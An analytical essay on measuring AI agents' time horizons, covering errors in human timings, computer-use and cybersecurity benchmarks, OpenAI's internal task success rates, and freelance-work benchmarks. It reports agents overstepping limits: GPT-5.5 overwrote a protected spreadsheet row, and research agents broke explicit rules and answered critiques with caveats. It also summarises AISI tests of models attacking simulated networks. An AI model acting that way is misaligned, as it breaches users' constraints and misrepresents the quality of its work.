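Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon in contractor time. That is 3.2 hours of expert time with a correction factor of 5, or 1.6 hours with a factor of 10. If horizons double every 131 days, the agent's successors would reach 16 hours of expert time about 10 months later with the smaller factor and 14 months with the larger one.

Both factors may be much too large for a task of this length. They come from four jobs that took maintainers five to 20 minutes, and contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more on each. The extra time looks more like a fixed period spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple of the maintainers' time. If it stayed at about 80 minutes, an expert would need 14 hours 40 minutes for a task that takes a contractor 16 hours, and the correction factor would be only 1.1. The SWE-bench timings fit this explanation, since contractors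 took far longer than estimated on easy problems and about as long as estimated on the longer ones.

On the other hand, long projects often draw on more context than short ones. An employee who knows which approaches failed last year, or which other team depends on the code, may save days. METR's experiment can't show how much this matters, because its longest task took a maintainer nearly four hours and the paper gives no contractor time for it.

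The correction might also shrink as horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new hires begin to finish onboarding and produce value around then. They suggest that an AI system able to do month-long tasks could acquire context as a new employee does. The system would need access to the colleagues and records that an employee learns from, and someone would have to spend time answering its questions.

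### Few attempts and missing times

The human times are imprecise even as measurements of contractors. METR typically has about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR had no usable measurement for about 66 of the 228 tasks (29%) in the newer suite, and used an expert's estimate instead. Few of the longest tasks have measured times, so these gaps matter most for current models.

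Such values can be badly wrong. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025), who wrote one of the HCAST tasks, complains that METR's data listed the easy version of the task as taking longer (18 hours) than the hard version (10 hours). Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the researchers had made as few tasks as they could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to create. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later revised the human time estimates of 26 existing tasks.

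METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages, which probably makes long tasks look too short. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish it. Counting such attempts would raise AI horizons, because the tasks the models solved would have longer estimated times.

Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures because some people lacked the right expertise, and because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move on to a task likely to pay better. The researchers also calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for AI models and got only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low.

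*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect human success rates are a better standard than a fixed 50%, which becomes harder for people to meet as tasks get longer. Comparing models with those rates suggests that AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. But if people failed mainly because they earned more by giving up, the rates understate what people can do and the projected date is too early.

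The averaging method matters less. According to METR, using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would increase estimated task lengths by about 25%. In METR's own tests, random errors in individual times also had little effect on the trend, because task lengths span a roughly 10,000-fold range.

Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out a greater risk to the recent trend. If METR consistently over- or underestimates the length of the long tasks it hasn't timed, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The measured time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, which implies a doubling time of about 100 days. If overestimated task lengths had doubled the later figure, the true horizon would be about six hours and the doubling time about 140 days.

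### An independent check

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much these errors affect the horizons and the doubling time. It is one person's analysis, posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, and AI wrote practically all of the code. METR averages the human times for each task and then treats the average as exact. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, including uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks that nobody completed.

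The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Applying a factor of 2.3 in either direction to a measured horizon of 16 hours gives a range of 7 to 37 hours, while counting the failures gives 20 to 24 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a milestone by about five months. Changing the doubling time by 10% shifts the date at which a 16-hour horizon reaches one work month (167 hours) by only about six weeks.

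ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the estimated doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had done them. Recent models' horizons would then be too low compared with older models', and true growth would be faster than METR's trend. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

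### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin thinks the way METR collected its human times is a much more serious problem than the realism of its tasks. HCAST's 140 participants came mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and each attempted about four tasks. He calculates that this left about three successful times per task, many of them from the same people. He calls generalising from such a sample to all software engineers "unscientific in the extreme".

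He also objects to how METR paid participants. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more money by working slowly. METR tried to offset this with bonuses. If a task took people four hours on average, someone on $60 an hour would receive an extra $120 for succeeding and another $240 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn that person $60 but might lose them the $240. But a person who didn't expect to be the fastest had little reason to hurry.

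The reanalysis partly answers the complaint about sample size. Having only a few human times per task makes the horizons less certain, but on ErnestScribbler's figures it barely affects the doubling time. If participants were all faster than typical engineers by the same proportion, or hourly pay slowed them all by the same proportion, the horizons would shift without changing the trend.

But reanalysing the same attempts can't show how engineers outside METR's network would have performed. The factor of 2.3 reflects differences among the people METR recruited, and the gap between contractors and maintainers was at least twice as large on all four timed tasks. The trend would also be wrong if the bias grew with task length, for instance because people paid by the hour slowed down mainly on long jobs. Witkin's objection is therefore a strong reason not to read a horizon as a precise number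 of hours for engineers in general, but a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons have grown exponentially.

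## Time horizons in other domains

Most jobs that AI might change have little to do with software, so METR's figures help forecast those changes only if they apply to other fields. Horizons may differ in length between fields. For example, an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a ten-minute one in an accounts department. Horizons may also grow at different rates, so that one field could fall further behind another every year. Finally, tasks that take people longer may be no harder for an agent, in which case a horizon has no clear meaning.

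### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks, covering software, mathematics, science questions, video, driving and computer use. METR could fit its usual curve to benchmarks that had results for each task or difficulty level. The others had only a total score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce the observed score.

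That assumption matters most when a score is far from 50%. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and an agent completes 20% of them. With a slope of 0.6, the agent's horizon is about 24 seconds. It would be 5 seconds with a slope of 0.3 and 46 seconds with a slope of 1. The slope also affects the growth rate. If the agent's successors raise the score from 20% to 80%, the horizon grows 25-fold with a slope of 0.6 and sevenfold with a slope of 1.

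METR set aside benchmarks where the time a task takes humans barely predicted success, using a slope under 0.25 as the cutoff. With a slope that low, small changes in performance produce large changes in the horizon. If an agent's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60%, its horizon grows from one hour to about three hours with a slope of 0.25, compared with 1.6 hours with a slope of 0.6.

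METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from images of the screen, were 40 to 100 times lower. It attributes the gap partly to poor perception. Physical work may be further behind. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes, when the best models had software horizons of several hours.

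The growth of time horizons looked more similar across domains than their lengths did. METR describes the trends in other domains as similarly exponential, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

### What a 50-fold gap does to a forecast

A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every 131 days, the field with shorter horizons reaches each milestone about two years after software.

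If the field with the shorter horizon also has slower horizon growth, the gap keeps widening. In the table, software starts with a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months, and the other field starts with a 19-minute horizon. The last column shows how long after software the other field reaches a one-month horizon (167 working hours).

| Doubling time in the other field | Gap after two years | Delay in reaching one month |
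|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.5 times | 14 months |
| 4 months | 50 times | 23 months |
| 6 months | 200 times | 41 months |
| 8 months | 400 times | 59 months |

Even when the other field's time horizon grows faster, it catches up slowly. With doubling times of three and four months, the two horizons would take more than five and a half years to meet. The growth rate is also much harder to measure than the gap, because measuring it requires comparable results from several generations of models.

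### Computer use since 2025

The original OSWorld benchmark consists of simple desktop computer tasks. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* noted in 2025 that people completed about 73% of them, with a median time of around 112 seconds, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. By June 2026 frontier agents scored 79–83%, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark's successor.

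If every task took 112 seconds and the slope were 0.6, that improvement would mean the horizon rose from about 70 seconds to ten minutes, or roughly three doublings. This conversion is rough, and a benchmark of two-minute tasks can't show how agents would do on longer ones.

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark designed by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finding employee details in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email can change what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence also conflicts, so the agent should ask the user before submitting.

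Claude Opus 4.8 did best but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Its average partial score was higher, at 54.8%, because agents often did most of a task and then got a detail wrong.

Success fell with task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. A fall from 22% at 30 minutes to 10% at two and a half hours would correspond to a slope of about 0.4, lower than METR's average but well above its cut-off of 0.25.

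The researchers nevertheless conclude that trends from software carry over only partly to computer use. They compared how long each task takes people with agents' average partial score on it, calling a task easy for agents if the score was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents. But 44% of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes were also hard, and only 11% were easy.

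Some of these short tasks require quick reactions or careful looking. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it without much thought, but the agent works from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

This is good evidence that the time humans need for a task leaves out something important about computer use. However, the group of short tasks seems small, since the percentages would fit as few as nine. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for easy and hard are somewhat arbitrary, and the scores are averages over five models of very different strength. Human time is still a reasonable guide to which tasks agents almost never finish.

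OSWorld 2.0 doesn't give a 50% horizon, because no model reached 50% at any task length. If the tasks under 45 minutes typically take half an hour, a 22% success rate on them and a slope of 0.6 would put the horizon at about seven minutes, close to the ten minutes implied by the older benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the software horizon was still very roughly 70 to 100 times as long as the computer-use horizon.

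On these figures, computer use has improved quickly but has not caught up. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several because it depends on an assumed slope and on two benchmarks with different scoring. An agent also fails an OSWorld 2.0 task if it gets a single detail wrong, which lowers its apparent horizon.

Better perception alone probably wouldn't close the gap, because agents could usually operate the software on the longer tasks but forgot instructions, overlooked new messages and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. These weaknesses would also matter in a long software project.

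Agents can sometimes avoid the visual part of the work. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, file operations and direct calls to other programs rather than by clicking. Progress on software tasks can therefore help with computer use, but bypassing the visual interface has risks. In one task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

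### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is one of the few other fields where researchers have measured horizons repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses self-contained tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI has experts' working times for over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

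AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports time horizons at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model released two months later, was 42 minutes on its newer task suite. Time horizons in cybersecurity therefore seem fairly close to those in software, especially since AISI's token limit lowers its figures.

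In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period and success rate. The two growth rates are close, but overlap between the tests weakens this as evidence of transfer. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and both organisations test skills that depend heavily on programming.

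Like METR, AISI lacks tasks long enough to measure the time horizons of the strongest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit.

AISI has tested models on simulated attacks against small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Both networks were undefended, and the agent started with access to them. A time horizon measured on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long an attack an agent could carry out against a company that was watching for it.

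The change from eight months to 4.7 months also shows how much an estimated doubling time can shift when it depends on a few models. AISI's first estimate made cyber capabilities appear to be growing much more slowly than software capabilities in METR's trend, but three months later most of the gap had disappeared.

There is less evidence on growth rates in other fields. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and found doubling times of 246 to 387 days depending on the type of task. If those differences are real, the ratio between the horizons of the fastest- and slowest-growing types doubles roughly every two years. But the researchers call the variation suggestive and noisy, because several categories contain only a few benchmarks. Results from models that can't reason in writing are also a poor guide to agents that work for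 hours.

### Text-based work in 22 groups of occupations

The broadest evidence on professional work casts doubt on whether a time horizon is the right measure. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on over 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept only tasks where AI seemed likely to save at least 10% of a worker's time. People with experience of the work then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

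The models' answers were acceptable 60% of the time. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, with the log-odds dropping by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in the time humans take. In METR's units, that is a slope of about 0.08 per doubling, far below 0.25, the threshold under which METR does not calculate horizons.

The next table converts the slopes for some of the 22 groups of occupations into the same units.

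| Occupations | Acceptable answers | Average task length | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 55% | 21 hours | 0.10 |
| Computing and mathematics | 56% | 20 hours | 0.09 |
| Management | 56% | 17 hours | 0.08 |
| Business and finance | 56% | 14 hours | 0.05 |
| Office and administrative support | 64% | 3 hours | 0.04 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 65% | 4 hours | 0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
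| Legal | 50% | 10 hours | −0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |

No group had a slope above 0.12, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero in about half of them. The data on legal work provide no evidence that a ten-hour task is harder for a model than a one-hour task.

A slope this low makes the doubling time misleading. Frontier models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. With a slope of 0.08, a ten-point rise is enough to raise the task length at which models succeed 60% of the time from 1.5 hours to over 60 hours. The published doubling time is therefore only 2.7 months, shorter than METR's for software, although a worker would have noticed only that one more answer in ten was usable.

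Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to track the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. They estimate that if that pace continued, models would produce minimally acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

The slope also affects how suddenly automation would arrive. Suppose a model's 50% horizon grows from one hour to 16. With METR's average slope, its success rate on four-hour tasks rises from 23% to 77%, but with a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 46% to 54%. In the first case, AI could go from usually failing at workers' tasks to usually succeeding within a year or two, while in the second it would improve gradually at short and long tasks alike.

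The low slopes probably have more to do with the form of the tasks and the way people judged them than with the difference between software and other professions, since even computing and mathematics has a slope of only 0.09 in this study. Each task had to fit into a single prompt containing all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They couldn't open files or talk to colleagues.

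If a job takes a person 20 hours, much of that time may go into finding information that the prompt already gives the model. The model would then be doing a much shorter task than the stated time suggests, and success would appear to depend little on task length. But the researchers chose only examples that workers considered realistic, and most answers were well under the word limit, so this may explain only part of the result.

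Errors in workers' estimates of task length would also flatten the slope. When the researchers applied their method to METR's data, the slope was four times as steep as in their own data. They calculate that human times would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the difference, which they consider implausible. Measurement error is probably not the main explanation, but it could still make their slopes somewhat too low.

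### When longer tasks aren't harder

Even within software, the time a task takes a human may not predict how hard it is for an AI agent. According to a METR note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. The note's author still doesn't know why, since one would expect more expensive jobs to take longer and be harder for an agent.

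Longer jobs may still have been harder, because price isn't the same as time. A client may pay more because a bug is urgent, or because nobody accepted the first offer. But the result does show that researchers can't use price as a substitute for human time when they have no timings. An agent that completes half of all $500 jobs might do just as well on $5,000 jobs, and a "price horizon" would then be meaningless. The share of jobs completed, or the money earned, would be a better summary.

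*The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises the broader objection that a common unit of time may not capture every kind of difficulty. Factoring an enormous number is hard because it takes so much computation, while persuading a head of state to end a war is hard for different reasons. Someone given ten times as long might solve the first problem but get no closer to solving the second.

The objection is strongest for work that depends on other people's decisions or on rare insight. It is weaker in fields where researchers have shown that AI success falls steadily as tasks take humans longer, because a horizon there summarizes observed results and doesn't require all difficulty to be of one kind. Whether a field fits this pattern can be tested. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing a plot of human time against estimated difficulty for AI alongside any horizon. For METR's software tasks, that plot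 shows that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

The same plot for accounting or nursing would show whether a time horizon is worth calculating in those fields before anyone extrapolates it. The plot requires timed tasks of widely varying length and repeated results from several models, which few fields outside software have.

<!-- Note to editor: the requested table of METR's July 2025 horizons and doubling times by domain is missing. The researcher's note on S4 records that the tool marked that post "not to be used" and barred looking for it at another address, so S4 is not used here; the study's method follows your brief, and its results come from S7 and S8. If S4 is cleared, the table belongs under "METR's comparison of nine benchmarks". -->

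## Success rates on real work: AI companies' own tasks and paid freelance projects

AI companies can study real work because their own researchers routinely give tasks to coding agents. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often those agents succeed. The figures suggest that agents reliably finish tasks that would take a person minutes, while benchmark results suggest hours. Part of this gap comes from how the companies count successes, and its size depends heavily on which success rate is compared.

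### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI first published its figures in September 2026. The tasks are the ones that members of its research organisation, including infrastructure builders and project managers, gave to agents. An AI agent that labels records of past work (an "agentic classifier") judged the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. It also removed any point on its chart that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

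In these September figures, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs one question answered during a six-hour task still saves nearly six hours of work, but a person who tells the agent where the bug is may have done the hard part for it.

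The headline figures in the November update from OpenAI are for tasks that agents complete on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, OpenAI also updated its methodology for the November report, so joining the two sets of figures into one series would be a mistake.

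Success varies more by kind of work than by task length. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for inference code. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models.

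Because success rates differ this much between types of task, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose staff delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25%. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself warned of this kind of effect. Part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

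Some evidence suggests that the mix of tasks changed in the agents' favour. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest published success rates. But OpenAI also reports in the same post that staff increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks. If staff also became more willing to delegate vaguer tasks of the same length, the figures would understate the agents' progress. The published success rates can't show which effect was larger.

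Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably inflates the agents' success rate. If the classifier couldn't judge 30% of tasks and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, their success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The true rate is more likely in the lower part of that range, because agents tend to do worse on work that is hard to check. TechRadar reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct, and a classifier could easily count some of these assignments as successes.

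### Google's nine minutes

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, according to Naam. He reads it as showing 80% success on tasks of around nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it does not measure growth.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report for the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. This broader assessment is consistent with a short time horizon. An agent that completes only short pieces of a project could still save researchers time, but someone would have to choose the pieces and put the results together.

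Naam's figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, also at 80% success. He adjusted it upward from OpenAI's raw data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He describes this adjustment only for OpenAI, so the difference between nine and 16 minutes doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's.

### What vague requests do to an 80% horizon

METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite, but nobody removes them from researchers' everyday requests. A human colleague would also fail if asked to fix a bug that doesn't exist. Counting such requests as agent failures makes the agent's time horizon look shorter than it would on a benchmark.

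To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a fixed share c of requests will fail whatever the agent does, and that METR's curve holds for the rest. The observed success rate is then

P(observed success) = (1 − c) × P(success on a workable request)

If 10% of requests are unworkable (c = 10%), an agent must succeed on 89% of the workable ones to reach an observed success rate of 80%. With the usual slope of 0.6, tasks must be 2.2 times shorter for the agent to succeed on 89% of them rather than 80%.

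| Requests that always fail | 50% horizon looks shorter by | 80% horizon looks shorter by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 15% | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| 20% | 1.8 times | no 80% horizon exists |

This adjustment is simpler than Naam's, but it shows why one is needed. Naam says that uncertainty about vague requests and faulty tools doesn't change his overall conclusions much, which is plausible if only about 5% of requests are unworkable. If the share is closer to 15%, the choice of adjustment changes the 80% horizon several-fold, and the 50% horizon would be a much safer basis for comparison.

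### Inferring a benchmark horizon from a capability index

Naam compares these figures with the horizons that benchmarks would predict for current models. METR hasn't measured an 80% horizon for every recent model, so the prediction goes through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon:

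h_new = h_old × 2^(rise in ECI / 5)

For example, a model that scores ten points more than one with a four-hour horizon should have a horizon of 16 hours.

Naam finds that the horizons inferred in this way are 33 times as long as the internal horizon for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. These ratios imply inferred horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI (33 × 16 minutes) and 6.2 hours for Google (41 × 9 minutes).

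These estimates don't go far beyond what METR has measured. On Naam's chart, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is four hours, and 8.8 hours is only 1.1 doublings, or 5.7 ECI points, above that. The estimate would be 10.7 hours if a doubling took four points instead of five, and 7.7 hours if it took six.

The starting value is less certain. *The Customer Is the Builder* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which would lower the estimate by nearly a quarter, but other reasonable curves can double METR's 80% horizons for recent models.

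Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate from Anthropic's internal version of the index. He concluded that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If he means 50% success, a slope of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of six to eight hours, close to the horizons behind Naam's ratios. Both estimates convert an index of benchmark scores into METR's units, so they aren't independent. Their agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that agents would succeed on tasks that long when staff at an AI company use them.

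### How much of the 33-fold gap is real?

METR's and OpenAI's human times probably assume different levels of familiarity with the code. METR mostly uses times from newcomers, and on short jobs in its own repository, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who already know the code, that difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam is aware of this correction but puts it at tenfold at most, which would still leave a gap of about threefold.

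Comparing 50% horizons also gives a smaller gap. OpenAI's October success rates were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of roughly two and a quarter to two and a half hours. Press accounts report a benchmark horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 16 to 18 times as long. The gap is still large, but it is about half of Naam's and much less sensitive to the share of impossible requests.

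The remaining gap is to be expected, because researchers' requests are messier than METR's tasks and the work succeeds only if someone wants to use the result.

Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters he criticises expected a gap between benchmark horizons and real-world ones, but he disagrees with them about its size and growth. Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology, uses Naam's chart against a critic who cites exponential trends in METR's horizons, ECI and RE-Bench. But the chart doesn't refute those trends, because benchmark horizons could be growing exponentially while horizons on real work are 30 times shorter and growing just as fast. Naam's case against short timelines therefore depends on the gap widening, and his evidence for that is weaker than his evidence that the gap exists.

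### Is the gap getting wider?

Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's estimate. At five points per doubling, these rates imply that benchmark horizons double every 3.7 to 4.3 months.

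The four success rates in the November update allow a rough check over a longer period, from March to October. Fitting METR's curve to each month separately gives a slope of 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. Alternatively, one can assume a slope of 0.6 in both months.

| Horizon and slope | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
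| 80%, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50%, slope of 0.6 | 40 min | 2 h 33 min | 3.6 months |
| 80%, slope of 0.6 | 8 min | 31 min | 3.6 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely grew, and its gap to the benchmark trend widened almost threefold in seven months. The gap didn't widen with a shared slope, because the horizon grew almost fourfold, as fast as OpenAI's index predicts. The shared slope still reproduces all four published success rates to within two percentage points, and a difference that small could easily come from the classifier or a change in the mix of tasks.

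The check relies on tasks of two hours or more, where agents succeed less than half the time. OpenAI also groups shorter tasks, which are a better guide to the task length at which success falls to 80%. If success on short tasks has barely risen since June, Naam is right that the 80% horizon has barely grown.

Slow growth in the 80% horizon still might not mean that the agents have improved slowly. Suppose researchers come to trust their agents and stop writing careful instructions, so that the share of unworkable requests rises from 5% to 10%. The 80% horizon would then look 1.6 times shorter than it otherwise would, and the 50% horizon only about 1.15 times shorter. The effect at 80% would hide more than half of the growth that OpenAI's index predicts from June to October.

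The 50% figures in the table are therefore better evidence about progress. They imply a doubling time of 3.6 to 5 months on OpenAI's own tasks, so progress on real work either matched progress on the benchmarks or was somewhat slower. Changes in what staff delegate could move that range in either direction. Naam also notes METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, but that index is built from benchmark scores, so it can't show whether benchmarks track real work.

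### Agents working without a researcher to steer them

OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and can step in when an agent goes wrong. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test without this help. A team at Princeton, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, recruited the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers and had them write down their main research questions. Frontier agents then had six days to answer these questions, with thousands of dollars to spend on computing and model use. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training.

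The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The Princeton team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When an AI review tool raised many of the problems that the experts later found, the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

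More time or money probably wouldn't have made these runs succeed. Both agents stopped with hours left and over half of their model budget unspent, although they could monitor their spending and the researchers had encouraged them to use the full budget. They also broke explicit rules on the length of the paper and on how long to explore before settling on an approach.

Two papers are far too few to give a success rate. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the failures fit an Infobae report in which OpenAI researchers say that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone builds on it. An agent with poor judgment can do well on OpenAI's measure if a researcher has already decided what is worth doing.

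### Professional tasks and freelance projects

Outside AI research, two benchmarks of paid work produced very different results for GPT-5 in late 2025. On *GDPval*, experts rated its work at least as good as a human professional's 39% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects to an acceptable standard. The best agent at the time, Manus, completed 2.5%.

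*GDPval* consists of tasks that experienced professionals based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial spreadsheet. The model gets a written request and any files it needs, and must produce the finished document. Another expert in the same occupation then compares it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. Scores have risen quickly since GPT-5. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of these comparisons.

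The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was close to 29 because a few took much longer.

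Differences in task length explain only a little of the difference in scores. The next table uses METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 to calculate the 50% horizon each result would imply for GPT-5, assuming all tasks in a benchmark are equally long.

| Measure | Human time assumed | GPT-5's success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's newer suite | varies by task | varies by task | 3 h 34 min |
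| *GDPval* | 6 h 44 min | 39% | about 4 h |
| Remote Labor Index | 11 h 30 min | 1.7% | about 6 min |

On *GDPval*, GPT-5 did about as well as its software horizon would predict, but on the Remote Labor Index its implied horizon was six minutes, more than 30 times shorter. That estimate is very uncertain because GPT-5 succeeded on only four of the 240 projects (1.7%). Given sampling error alone, its true success rate could be as high as about 4%, which would triple the implied horizon but still leave it more than ten times shorter than the software horizon.

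Success rates depend heavily on the kind of product. Much of the work in *GDPval* ends in text, slides or a spreadsheet, which language models produce readily. Many of the freelance projects end in a video, a three-dimensional model or a playable game, so an agent has to operate specialised software and see whether the result looks right. METR found a gap of similar size, 40 to 100 times, between software and visual computer use.

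The standards for success also differ. An expert can prefer a model's report to a colleague's even if both need corrections, so a win on *GDPval* doesn't mean the report is usable unchanged. A freelance client who ordered an animation, a logo and matching title cards needs all of them to work. If a project has five parts and an agent gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole project right about 3% of the time.

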